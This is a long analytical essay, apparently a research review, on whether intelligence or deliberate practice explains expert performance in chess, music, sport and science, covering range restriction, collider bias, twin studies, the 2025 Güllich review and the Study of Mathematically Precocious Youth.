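Suppose that a few lucky games or a spell of bad form can move a player's rating by 50 points. This hardly changes the order of players whose ratings differ by 1,500 points, but it can reverse the order of players within 100 points of one another. Any other influence on rating that is unrelated to ability has the same effect. This is why range restriction weakens the correlation between rating and ability, even if ability helps each player as much as before.

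Psychologists have a standard formula for the expected size of this effect:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the standard deviation in the restricted group divided by the standard deviation in the full group. r′ is the correlation to expect in the restricted group if nothing else has changed. When u is 1, there is no restriction and r′ equals r, and as u approaches zero, r′ does too.

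In the meta-analysis, ratings within the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148, compared with 200 for the Elo system as a whole, so u is 148/200 = 0.74. The correlation among unranked players was 0.32, so the numerator of the formula is 0.74 × 0.32 = 0.237. The denominator is the square root of 1 − 0.102 + 0.056, or 0.977. Dividing gives an expected correlation of about 0.24.

The narrow range would reduce the correlation from 0.32 to 0.24, a little less than half of the fall to the observed 0.14. The interval around 0.14 runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so 0.24 is only just compatible with the data. The corrected figures fit this explanation less well. The formula gives a fall from 0.33 to 0.25, but the corrected correlation among ranked players is 0.10. If the 337 ranked players were one simple sample, the interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.01 to 0.20 and would exclude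 0.25. On these assumptions, something besides the narrow range lowered the correlation.

However, the formula's assumptions are doubtful. It compares a full group with part of that group, but the unranked players were children who took chess tests, so their correlation of 0.32 may differ from the correlation among rated adults across the full range. It also assumes that skill rises linearly with ability, with the same scatter at every level.

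The answer depends most on the spread of ratings in the full group. A value of 200 may be too low for everyone who has learned chess, since beginners are rated 600 to 800 and grandmasters 2500 or more. If the true figure were 300, u would be 0.49, the expected correlation would be about 0.16 (0.17 with the corrected figures), and range restriction would explain most of the decline. Range restriction could therefore explain anything from about a third of the decline to most of it, and the chess studies do not contain enough information to narrow this down.

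Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, show how easily chess researchers end up studying a narrow range of skill. Many use the International Chess Federation's rating list, which at first included only players rated above 2200. The federation lowered the threshold to 2000 in the 1990s and has since admitted average players. The German federation records all its members, including novices. In 2008 each list had about 120,000 players, but only the highest ratings on the German list overlapped with the lowest on the international one.

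Players on the international list first appear at around age 10 with a rating of about 1900, then improve slowly until 39. Players on the German list start much lower and improve faster, but peak at the same age. After the peak, players on the international list decline faster. A researcher with only the international list would miss most of the learning, because it happened before the players qualified for inclusion. A list of successful players can therefore give the wrong answer about how people become successful. Vaci and colleagues had no intelligence scores, so their comparison cannot show how much a narrow range lowers the correlation with ability.

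### How selecting the best distorts the picture

Selection can also create relationships that do not exist in the population. Suppose that performance is the sum of ability and practice, that both count equally, and that the two are normally distributed and unrelated to each other. In the whole population, each then correlates with performance at 0.71 and explains half of the variance.

Among the top 1% of performers, the standard deviation of performance is only 0.31 times that of the population. Putting u = 0.31 and r = 0.71 into the formula gives a correlation with performance of about 0.30 for both ability and practice. Each therefore explains 9% of the variance in this group, compared with 50% in the population. Selection doesn't change how much an extra unit of ability would improve anyone's performance.

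Within this group, ability and practice also correlate at about −0.82, although they are unrelated in the population. Someone with modest ability or little practice must be very high on the other factor to reach the top 1%, and very few people are very high on both. A researcher who studied only these top performers might conclude that talent makes people practise less. Statisticians call this collider bias, a misleading association that arises when researchers select a sample by an outcome that both factors influence.

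If the researcher measures both factors, a statistical analysis can recover the true weights, because in this example nothing else affects performance. In real life, other things such as coaching, health and luck also affect it. The last two columns of the table add a third, unmeasured influence that is as important as the other two and unrelated to them.

| | Two influences, everyone | Two influences, top 1% | Three influences, everyone | Three influences, top 1% |
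|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of ability with performance | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of ability with practice | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Estimated effect of ability after accounting for practice (true effect = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

When there is a third influence, the false correlation between ability and practice is weaker, but the analysis now underestimates the effect of each by about three quarters, even though it accounts for practice. Accounting for practice is therefore not enough to solve the problem for researchers who study only top performers.

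In these examples ability and practice lose predictive power equally, but among the Oxfordshire boys practice still correlated with rating at 0.69, while IQ correlated negatively. Selection can produce this pattern too, if ability affects entry into the group more than it affects later performance. Bilalić and colleagues selected the boys because they played in competitions, and a bright child might enter competitions for many reasons, such as an encouraging teacher.

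Suppose that rating depends three times as much on practice as on ability, and that the 40% of children who score highest on an equal weighting of the two go on to compete. Among all children, ability would correlate with rating at 0.32 and practice at 0.95. Among those who compete, the correlation for practice would still be 0.95, but the one for ability would be −0.22. Higher ability raises every child's rating in this example, but its correlation with rating is negative among competitors because the less able ones have practised much more.

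Selection may have had this effect in a study of young chess players in Oxfordshire. In the full group of 57 children, those with higher IQs had practised more (a correlation of 0.44). Bilalić and colleagues suggest that early success encourages bright children to keep playing. But among the 23 competitive boys, those with higher IQs had practised less (a correlation of −0.44). The researchers thought the less intelligent boys might have needed more practice to reach a similar level, which is the pattern collider bias would produce. With only 23 boys, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.72 to −0.03, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or close to zero.

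Selection is therefore a good explanation for the low correlation in this study, but that does not prove that ability matters among grandmasters. The correlation among strong players would also be low if knowledge replaced ability.

### What these comparisons can settle

Comparing players at one point in time is enough to establish that ability and chess skill go together in the chess-playing population as a whole, but it is less informative about why. Chess might make people more intelligent, for example. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players outscore non-players on mental tests by about half a standard deviation, or 7 to 8 IQ points. In the experiments they pooled, chess lessons appeared to raise children's scores on mental and school tests by about a third of a standard deviation.

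Most of that improvement may come from the excitement of doing something new or from expecting to get better. Only one of the chess experiments gave the comparison group another activity to rule this out, and its benefit was just 0.10 standard deviations. In similar experiments with music lessons, the benefit fell from 0.25 to 0.03 when the comparison group had another activity. Sala and Gobet conclude that bright people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. That seems the better explanation, though the experiments were with children and cannot rule out some effect of a lifetime of serious play.

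The best players may be unusually able as a group even where ability explains little of the difference between them. In the example with two influences, ability explains only 9% of the differences within the top 1%, but the average IQ in that group is about 128. Bilalić and colleagues found something similar in Oxfordshire. IQ did not help to predict which of the competitive boys were strongest, but their average IQ was 133 and the lowest was 108. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the test's norms were more than ten years old and population scores tend to rise over time. Even so, the competitive boys scored 19 points higher than the other children on the same test. They had also practised far more, so the gap does not prove that high intelligence was necessary.

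To show that ability matters less as players improve, researchers would need to measure beginners and masters of similar ages in the same way. They would also need many more players. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between correlations of 0.32 and 0.14 requires about 435 people in each group. The entire meta-analysis had fluid reasoning scores for only 337 ranked players, across ten samples.

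A more direct test is to measure players' knowledge and see whether ability matters less among those who know more. Hambrick and colleagues describe a poker study in which Meinz and colleagues tested 155 students with a wide range of experience. Poker knowledge explained about 36% of the variance in skills such as judging the strength of a hand, and working memory explained another 7%. Working memory helped the more knowledgeable students about as much as it helped the others. This counts against the circumvention hypothesis at the students' skill levels, but they were not professional players.

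Even a very large study that compares players at one point in time would miss people who have already quit. National records such as the German list help because they include weak players, but they cover people only from when they join the federation. If less able players tend to quit unless they practise unusually hard, those who remain will give a distorted picture of how ability affects learners. Testing people early and tracking them, including those who quit, would avoid this problem, and a 2019 study that followed chess players over time partly does this.

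## Practice histories of top performers

If practice becomes the main predictor of performance at the highest level, the best performers should have practised more than the people just below them. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) tested this by asking musicians in Berlin to estimate how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up their instrument.

### The Berlin musicians

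The first of the two studies covered 30 violin students at the city's music academy, in three groups of ten. Professors named the best students, who seemed likely to have careers as soloists, and a second group of good students. The third group was training to teach music, in a department with lower entry standards. By age 18, the best students had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good students for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. In the second study, 12 expert pianists had practised for about 7,600 hours by the same age, and 12 amateurs for about 1,600.

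By early adulthood, the most accomplished musicians had averaged around 10,000 hours of practice. As Hambrick and colleagues recount, Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* called this the magic number of true expertise, and Ericsson wrote in the Harvard Business Review that even the most gifted people need at least ten years or 10,000 hours of intense training before they win international competitions. But the musicians' figure was an average, not a minimum, and the Argentinian chess players who became masters needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours. This range shows how poorly one number can describe individuals, though it does not refute Ericsson's claim, because a chess master is still far from winning international competitions.

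The future teachers had chosen a different career, so it is not surprising that they had practised less. The comparison between the best and the good students matters more for the claim about top performers. These two groups each recorded about 24 hours of practice alone in diaries they kept for a week. The evidence that the best students had practised more therefore came from the students' memories of earlier years.

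Macnamara and Maitra repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), with 13 violinists in each of three groups. Neither the interviewers nor the violinists knew who belonged to which group, so expectations were less likely to influence the answers. Macnamara (2026) lists the study as preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan in advance, and its data are public. By age 20, the best and the good violinists had both practised for about 11,000 hours, and the least accomplished group for about 6,000. Practice explained about a quarter of the differences in skill, compared with about half in the original study.

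Practice therefore distinguished the weakest group from the two stronger ones, but not the best from the good. With only 13 people in each group, however, the replication could not reliably detect a difference of less than about one standard deviation, so the best violinists could have practised somewhat more than the good ones without the study showing it.

### Results from many studies

Larger collections of studies give similar results. Hambrick and colleagues describe an early analysis in which the average correlation between practice and performance was 0.49 across six studies of chess and 0.43 across eight studies of music. After correction for measurement error, practice explained 34% of the variance in chess and 30% in music. These are large effects for psychology. But the 1993 article claimed that practice could largely account for differences in performance, which would seem to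 require explaining more than half of the variance.

In 2014 Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald published a meta-analysis of 88 studies, after screening more than 11,000 articles. The table gives the figures from their later correction.

| Field | Variance in performance that deliberate practice explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
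| All fields | 14% |

The 1% figure for professions is a poor guide to how much a manager or a programmer gains from experience. It may be low because professionals learn mostly by doing their jobs, and the meta-analysis did not count ordinary work as deliberate practice. Performance is also harder to measure in a profession than in chess.

The figures given earlier for athletes come from a second meta-analysis, published in 2016, in which practice explained about 20% of the variance in performance overall but 1% among athletes at national level or above. The result was much the same whether athletes practised alone or in a group.

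Range restriction could explain most of this decline. If practice explains 20% of the variance among all athletes, the formula for range restriction predicts that it will explain only about 2% among the top 1% of athletes. So the finding that practice explains 1% of the variance among elite athletes does not show that they gain nothing from it. But range restriction could also hide the influence of general ability, and a follower of Ericsson who uses it to dismiss the 1% figure would have to accept that.

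### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis because the activities they counted did not meet his criteria for deliberate practice. If the studies mixed effective training with much less effective kinds, they would have underestimated how much effective training helps.

Hambrick and colleagues answer that Ericsson had used several of the same studies as evidence for his own view. He co-wrote one of them, a study of darts players that described its results as support for one of the main tenets of the 1993 theory. He had once praised another, a study of chess players by Neil Charness and colleagues, as the most compelling and detailed evidence that designed training is crucial in chess. Hambrick and colleagues also point out that Ericsson at first counted team training as deliberate practice but later said it did not meet all the criteria.

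Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, denied that he had changed his definition of deliberate practice. He wrote that the concept came from a search for the features of practice that had improved performance in the laboratory, and that the same five criteria had defined it from the start. A theorist may well come to understand a concept better and reject evidence he once accepted, but critics can't test his theory if he decides which studies count only after they have been done.

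A better test of the stricter definition is whether it predicts performance more closely. In 2019 Ericsson and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies from the meta-analysis, leaving out those in which the practice did not seem purposeful enough. Practice then explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after correction for measurement error. The 29% figure is about twice the original estimate, so the definition matters. The 61% figure depends on assuming very noisy measures, with reliabilities of about 0.75 for practice and 0.63 for performance. Chess ratings, for example, are more reliable than that.

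The 1993 study counted all solitary practice as deliberate practice, although its article said that teachers design such practice. Macnamara and Maitra's violin replication measured both kinds, and teacher-designed practice did not explain more of the differences in skill than solitary practice did. The violinists also thought teacher-designed practice was less relevant to improving. The narrower definition is therefore unlikely to support the claim that practice explains most of the differences among top performers.

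### Problems with recalled hours

Nearly all these studies depend on people's memories of how much they practised, often ten or more years earlier. The reliability figures mentioned earlier measure only whether people give the same answer twice, so a violinist who overestimates her childhood practice by half both times will seem perfectly reliable.

Unlike random errors, biased memories can make practice look more important than it is. For example, a successful musician who believes in hard work may remember practicing more than they did. In the original figures of the 2014 meta-analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance in performance in studies that used interviews about the past, 12% in those that used questionnaires and 5% in those that used logs. The figure for logs may be lower partly because they cover only a few weeks of recent practice rather than a lifetime. Even so, it is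 worrying that the effect was smallest where hours were counted most accurately.

The studies also leave out most of the people who practised and failed. All the Berlin violinists had won places at a music academy. Suppose 1,000 children each practise for 10,000 hours, 20 become soloists, and nobody succeeds with less practice. A researcher who interviews only the soloists will find that they all practised for 10,000 hours, but will not learn that 98% of the children who did the same never became soloists. Practice is necessary in this example, but it does not distinguish the soloists from the other 980 children.

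Even a complete and accurate practice record would leave doubt about cause and effect, because musical children may practise more. In *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (2014), Mosing, Madison and colleagues tested this with 10,500 Swedish twins. Hours of practice correlated with musical ability at 0.18 to 0.36, but when one identical twin had practised more than the other, the two did equally well on the ability tests. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same upbringing, so this suggests that something they share influenced both practice and test performance. The researchers' analysis pointed mainly to genes.

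The tests measured how well the twins could tell rhythms, melodies and pitches apart, not how well they played an instrument. A twin who practiced the piano probably played it better than a co-twin who had never played. The study is good evidence that practice does little for basic musical hearing, and a good reason to be careful about inferring cause from the correlations, but it can't show that practice does little for performance.

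Ullén (2024), in *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory*, used a similar test with 6,471 twins to examine a prediction closer to the circumvention hypothesis. If practice lets people bypass their inborn limits, genetic differences should matter less among people who practise a lot. On average, genes accounted for half of the differences in test scores. People who practised more differed less from one another, but only because upbringing and other non-genetic factors had less influence. Genetic differences were as large as among people who practised less, so they made up a bigger share of the total. For example, if genes and everything else each contribute 50 units of variance among beginners, and practice reduces the non-genetic part to 30, the genetic share rises from 50% to about 63%.

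This is evidence against the idea that practice makes inborn differences irrelevant, at least for musical hearing. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the genes that affect musical hearing may have little effect on intelligence.

### World-class performers in the 2025 review

A review by Güllich and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, combines 19 datasets on 34,839 adult international top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. Two of its four authors, Hambrick and Macnamara, are among Ericsson's main critics. The review examines whether outstanding young people and outstanding adults are the same people, and how the very best adults differ from those just below them.

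In most fields, top young performers and top adult performers are about 90% different people. In sport, for example, 82% of international-level juniors never reach that level as adults, and 72% of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. The researchers measure overlap by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. Since 18% of the juniors reach international level as adults and 28% of the adults had reached it as juniors, the overlap is 1 / (1/0.18 + 1/0.28 − 1), or about 12%.

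This measure makes early success look less informative than it is. If half of all junior stars became adult stars, and half of all adult stars had been junior stars, the overlap would be only a third. The review also reports that the top 1% of children on tests of mental ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. Because one group is five times as large as the other, they would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner. In chess, 77 children ranked in the world's top ten for under-14s between 2001 and 2006, but only 26 players ranked in the adult top ten between 2015 and 2024, so most of the children could not have been among them.

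Early success predicts adult success very well. In seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times as high for those who had competed at junior international level as for those who had not. Most senior internationals still had not competed at that level as juniors, because more than 99% of young athletes never do. Güllich and colleagues say this, but it is easy to miss beside the claim that successful juniors and successful adults are largely separate groups.

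Their more surprising finding concerns the highest levels of adult performance, where those who went furthest had often made a slower start.

| Field | The very best | The group just below | Early record of the very best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | Lower level of competition in their teens |
| Physics and chemistry | 330 Nobel laureates | 1,595 nominees who had not won | Lower citation ranking early in their careers |
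| Chess | 15 players ranked in the world's top 3 | 9 players ranked 4th to 10th | 62 Elo points lower at age 14, but 48 higher at their peak |

The chess result is the weakest. It rests on 24 players, and if the ratings of such players at 14 typically vary by about 150 points, chance alone would often produce a 60-point gap between groups this small. The comparison also includes no data on practice. A reader of The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, objected to the review's use of Viswanathan Anand as an example of someone who seemed less remarkable when young. Anand was India's national champion at 16 and world junior champion at 17, so he was slow only compared with the other best players in the world.

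World-class athletes also had broader experience than national-class athletes. They had practised their main sport less, and had on average spent nine years of their childhood and adolescence playing two other sports. They had practised other sports more than national-class athletes by about half a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen world-class athlete would have done more of this practice than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64% of the time.

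For scientists, the review compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates were less likely to have had a scholarship as students and took longer to become full professors, but had more experience of other disciplines and of work outside science. In a larger comparison of 510 laureates with 2,900 members of leading scientific academies, the laureates also had more artistic and practical pursuits outside science. Such hobbies are not much like training in a second sport, and biographers probably record them more thoroughly for Nobel laureates than for other scientists, which would exaggerate the difference.

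The studies of composers and film directors measure something different, because their subjects were already working in their field. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, an opera tended to be less successful if its composer had already written many of the same type, and more successful if he had written many operas of all types. In another study, scientists, artists and film directors tended to produce their most influential runs of work after several years of trying different subjects or styles.

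Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People who try several fields may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. They may also become better at learning in general, because they have met more kinds of problems and more ways of being taught. Or they may avoid the injuries, burnout and boredom that end many careers. The data on top performers cannot distinguish among these explanations. The second would matter most for the question about experience, because it would mean experience in one field can partly replace experience in another. Macnamara told Purdue University that she would like to know whether an autonomous system that learns several related skills would also do better at something else.

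According to the review, many world-class performers still did considerable practice in their own field, and many were already better than most of their peers when young.

### The dispute over collider bias

Critics soon objected that the review's sample selection could have produced the negative relationship between early and later success. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the finding reflected collider bias, and noted that short players seem to do well in today's NBA, presumably because they need exceptional skill to get into the league.

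Michel Nivard made the argument more fully. He concluded that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, but that the relationship reverses among the elite as "the mechanical consequence of selection" (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, a 2025 Danish blog post). The later preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* adds that the size of this effect depends heavily on how narrowly researchers define the elite and on who remains in the sample.

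The strength of the objection depends on how people entered the samples. If researchers choose people only by their adult performance, the correlation with early performance should shrink, according to the usual formula, but not turn negative. A reversal is much easier to explain if early success also helped people get into the sample. One reader at The Common Reader claimed that the review's samples were selected on both early and adult success. That seems unfair to the review's main comparisons, which start with adults at two levels of performance and look back at their youth.

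But early success can affect who reaches the lower of those two levels. A junior champion may get a place in a national squad, with coaching and funding that keep her in the sport for years. A late developer gets no such help and may stay only if she improves a great deal. Likewise, a scientist who became famous early may get Nobel Prize nominations without doing work that deserves the prize. The invented numbers below illustrate what could happen to 10,000 young athletes.

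| | 100 early stars | 9,900 others |
|---|---|---|
| Become world-class | 10 (10%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Become national-class but not world-class | 30 (30%) | 100 (1%) |
| World-class share of those who reach either level | 25% | 33% |

In this example, an early star is 20 times as likely as anyone else to become world-class. But among adults who have reached at least national class, the former stars are less likely to be world-class, because being an early star raises the chance of reaching at least national class by an even larger factor. A researcher who studied only the 190 successful adults would correctly find that the best of them were less often early stars, but would be wrong to conclude that early success had held anyone back.

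Güllich and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. In their review, they reject both range restriction and regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, as explanations for the reversal, but neither is the same as collider bias. They also argue that researchers have to compare the best people in the world with the rest of the elite to learn how the two groups differ. Purdue University's *Publications* lists two replies by the four authors, published as letters in *Science* in 2026: "Associations and populations" and "Target population, sampling, and relevant conclusions".

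Their defence is reasonable as a description of the elite. Someone choosing among athletes who have already reached national level might well want to know that those who started more slowly have more often gone on to win medals. But the comparison is a poor basis for advising children, who have not yet reached any level. Güllich nevertheless recommends, in his university RPTU's press release *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, that young people should not specialise too early and should pursue two or three disciplines. This may be good advice, if only because it reduces injuries and burnout. To find out whether it produces more champions, researchers would have to count the children who tried several sports and never became good at any of them.

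## Scientists and chess players followed over time

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by testing people when they are young and following all of them, including those who give up. This way, later success cannot affect who enters the sample. Choosing children for high ability still narrows the range of ability, but it does not create a false link between ability and practice.

The earlier example in which performance is the sum of ability and practice shows the difference. Ability and practice correlated at −0.82 among the top 1% of performers, but they would remain unrelated among the top 1% of children by ability. The correlation between ability and performance would be 0.30 in either group. Among the children, however, each extra unit of ability would still raise average performance by a full unit, even if unmeasured coaching mattered just as much, provided that abler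 children did not get better coaching. A study of this kind should therefore focus more on comparing what more and less able children go on to achieve than on correlations.

### Eminent scientists and the threshold idea

Early research on eminent scientists started with people who had already succeeded and looked back over their lives. In the 1950s the psychologist Anne Roe interviewed and tested such scientists and compared the different fields (Wai and Brown, 2021, *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*). Like the interviews with the Berlin violinists, this method leaves out people who tried and failed, so it cannot show whether a higher test score improves someone's chances of success.

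Many people believe that intelligence stops making a difference above an IQ of about 120. According to *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016), Ericsson and Gladwell helped to popularise this threshold idea, which holds that concentrated practice matters much more than extra ability beyond that point. The circumvention hypothesis is easily confused with it, but says that intelligence matters less as people learn more about their field. If there is a threshold at 120, a physics student with an IQ of 150 has no advantage over one with an IQ of 130, even in the first week. Under circumvention, the first student may lead for years before the second catches up.

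Lewis Terman's study of young people with high IQs, which began in 1921, is weak evidence for a threshold because Nobel Prizes are so rare. Supporters of a threshold often cite it because few of its subjects became distinguished scientists, and because Terman had rejected two boys who later won Nobel Prizes, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, whose IQ of 129 was too low. But if one child in a million wins a Nobel Prize, and children with very high IQs are 100 times as likely to, a sample of 1,000 such children would have only about a 10% chance of including a future winner. Terman's test was also highly verbal, as Lubinski and Benbow point out in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006), so it may have underrated the two future physicists.

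Other researchers have looked for a threshold in creativity, but Wai and Brown found little consistent evidence for one. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and their thresholds differed, while larger studies found none. Most recent research on creative achievement uses a single questionnaire in which people report their own accomplishments, so it is not a very good guide to the careers of leading scientists.

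### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have picked out Shockley and Alvarez. In 1968 he met Joseph Bates, a bored 12-year-old who was so far ahead of the adults in his computing class that he taught programming to graduate students. Three years later Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) to find such children, help them and follow their later lives. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later took over the study, which has followed more than 5,000 people.

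Most participants first scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. At about 12 or 13 they then took the SAT, a college entrance test for people four or five years older. The harder test matters because very able children nearly all score close to the maximum on tests for their own age, and by the end of high school they do so on the SAT too. A researcher who used those later scores might find that they predicted little and wrongly conclude that ability beyond a certain level makes no difference. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue in *Intellectual Precocity* that earlier research had flaws of this kind. They add that a fair study needs a large sample, achievements that few people reach, and enough time for people to become experts.

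The table shows the three groups that SMPY chose by SAT score in the 1970s and early 1980s.

| Group | People | Minimum score (mathematics or verbal) | Ability level | Doctorate by about age 33 (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 | 2,188 | 390 or 370 | Top 1% | 26%, 21% |
| 1976–79 | 778 | 500 or 430 | Top 0.5% | 31%, 32% |
| 1980–83 | 501 | 700 or 630 | Top 0.01% | 50%, 60% |

The doctorates include professional degrees in law and medicine, which only 1 to 2% of Americans have. The percentages for the last group cover only people who scored at least 700 in mathematics, of whom 24 were women. If about 30% of the middle group and 50% of the most able earned doctorates, the odds of a doctorate rise from 0.43 to 1, a factor of about 2.3.

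The three groups grew up at slightly different times, which could explain part of the trend, so in 2005 Wai, Lubinski and Benbow compared people within the first two groups. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the mathematics test and the bottom quarter 455. More than 20 years later, the top quarter had done better on every outcome: doctorates, income, patents and tenure at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. A similar analysis of over 2,300 participants, based on the sum of their mathematics and verbal scores, also found that the top quarter was more likely to have published scientific or literary work.

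Lubinski and Benbow stress that over a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%. Most of that range contains very few people, though. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter of the top 1% averages about 136 and the top quarter about 147. This 11-point difference is large enough to test the threshold idea, because both averages are well above 120. The results are strong evidence against a threshold at 120 for these outcomes.

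In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether ability had helped these people only by getting them into good universities. Among 1,586 participants, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication than others with the same highest degree, whether it was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Collider bias would tend to hide this pattern, because the less able people who earn doctorates are probably more determined on average, so finding it anyway makes the result more convincing.

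Tenure at a major research university is a harder test of scientific eminence than a single patent or paper, and the advantage of extreme ability is less clear there. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1% of 1,650 people from the first two groups had earned tenure at such a university about four decades after the test. Among people in the top 1 in 10,000, the figure was 7.5% in SMPY and 4.3% in a similar group from Duke University. Researchers had followed these two top groups for only about three decades, so more of their members may have earned tenure since.

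Most of these children did not become eminent. Only 2.3% of the 1,650 participants were top executives at well-known companies. The psychologist Jonathan Wai told Clynes that children who test in the top 1% tend to become leading scientists, chief executives, senators and billionaires, but it would be more accurate to say that such people were often in the top 1% as children.

SMPY also followed students who, in 1992, were in their first or second year at the best American graduate schools for mathematics, science and engineering. By their mid-thirties, these students and the people in the top 1 in 10,000 had secured tenure-track jobs at the 50 top-ranked universities at similar rates. So one test score at 12 predicted this kind of success about as well as admission to a leading graduate department did more than ten years later. But the graduate students, who had already committed to a technical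 field, were more likely to have earned patents (26.6%, compared with 14.5% of the early high scorers and 19.0% of those who had qualified through mathematics).

### What a mathematics test at 13 measures

The SMPY results would be weaker evidence about general ability if the highest-scoring children simply had a head start in mathematics. Lubinski and Benbow think the SAT mostly tests reasoning at age 12, because few of the children had formally studied algebra. Children that young often have to work out methods that a 17-year-old has learned in class. Daniel Keating, who helped with the first tests, told Clynes that he was surprised how many children solved problems they had not met in their lessons.

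However, children can also learn mathematics outside school. Bates's parents had sent him to a university computing course, and other children may have read textbooks for fun. A high score at 13 can therefore reflect experience as well as reasoning. The children may also have had more experience because they learned quickly or enjoyed the subject, which makes experience and reasoning harder to separate.

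The combined mathematics and verbal score is a better measure of general ability, and it predicted a wide range of achievements. In *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 people and found that those who were relatively better at mathematics tended to be creative in different fields from those who were relatively better at verbal reasoning. In a 2010 review whose abstract appears in Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues conclude that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, and the pattern of abilities predicts the field.

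Spatial ability, such as imagining how an object looks from another side, also helps predict a person's field. Harrison Kell and colleagues studied 563 participants who had taken spatial tests in adolescence, 160 of whom had a patent or a scholarly publication by age 48. Mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in which of four kinds of creative work these people had done, and spatial ability explained another 7.5%. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the analysis was about the kind of work, so it provides little evidence on whether spatial ability makes a scientist more productive. Clynes, however, applies nearly the same percentages to the number of patents and publications people produced.

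These findings are consistent with achievement depending on both general and more specific abilities. A child who reasons well about mathematics will probably do well in many subjects, but may do best in physics or engineering. The evidence does not show that someone with high general ability would be equally good at everything.

The same difficulty is greater with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that contestants with higher scores later published more mathematics. Since countries send their best young mathematicians, this suggests that differences in talent still matter among extraordinarily talented people. But contestants often train for years on similar problems, so their scores also reflect practice in the same field as their later research. Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants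 from poorer countries later published less than those from richer countries with the same scores, which suggests that opportunity matters too.

### Ability and practice in Austrian chess players

Chess offers a more direct way to study how ability and practice combine, because federations record both ratings and games. Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues tracked 90 Austrian tournament players aged 10 to 77 in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (2019). Grabner, Stern and Neubauer had already found a correlation of 0.35 between IQ and rating in the same players. The new study used their half-yearly ratings from 1994 to 2016 and measured practice by the number of tournament games they played each year. It focused on numerical intelligence, the kind most closely related to their ratings.

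Players with higher numerical intelligence gained more from the same number of games. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and lost less of their strength in old age. Grabner, a co-author, suggested in a University of Graz press release that these players were better at calculating moves, which matters because no player can memorise every position. If so, players need reasoning as well as pattern recognition.

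Statisticians say two factors interact when one changes the effect of the other. The invented ratings below show why an interaction makes it hard to say whether ability or practice matters more.

| | 20 games a year | 60 games a year | Gain from playing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 1500 | 1600 | 100 |
| Higher ability | 1600 | 1850 | 250 |
| Advantage of higher ability | 100 | 250 | |

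The strongest player here is 350 points ahead of the weakest. If we start with the weakest player and add practice first, practice accounts for 100 points and ability for the other 250. If we add ability first, ability accounts for 100 and practice for 250. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the lead is due to practice. Vaci and colleagues concluded that it is futile to weigh the two against each other. The press release nevertheless stated that intelligence and practice are equally important, which does not follow from an interaction.

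The circumvention hypothesis predicts that the advantage of higher ability shrinks with practice, but the study found that it grows. The choice of scale can create or remove this kind of pattern, but Elo points mean the same thing at every level, since a player 100 points ahead should always score about 64%. The result fits Schmidt and Hunter's idea that abler people learn more from the same experience.

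However, the study has serious weaknesses. The players took the intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004, about halfway through the period, so for the earlier years researchers measured ability after achievement. Tournament games are also a rough substitute for practice because they leave out private study and coaching. None of the players had a grandmaster's rating when they took the tests, so the results cannot show whether ability still matters at that level.

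In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, the statistician Bruno Wiesend (2022) objected that the analysis treated about 20 observations of each player as if they came from different people. This is a good objection. If a player's ratings at different times correlate at 0.9, the 1,800 or so observations would contain about as much information on the differences between players as 1,800 / (1 + 19 × 0.9), or 99, independent ones, and the study would appear far more precise than it was.

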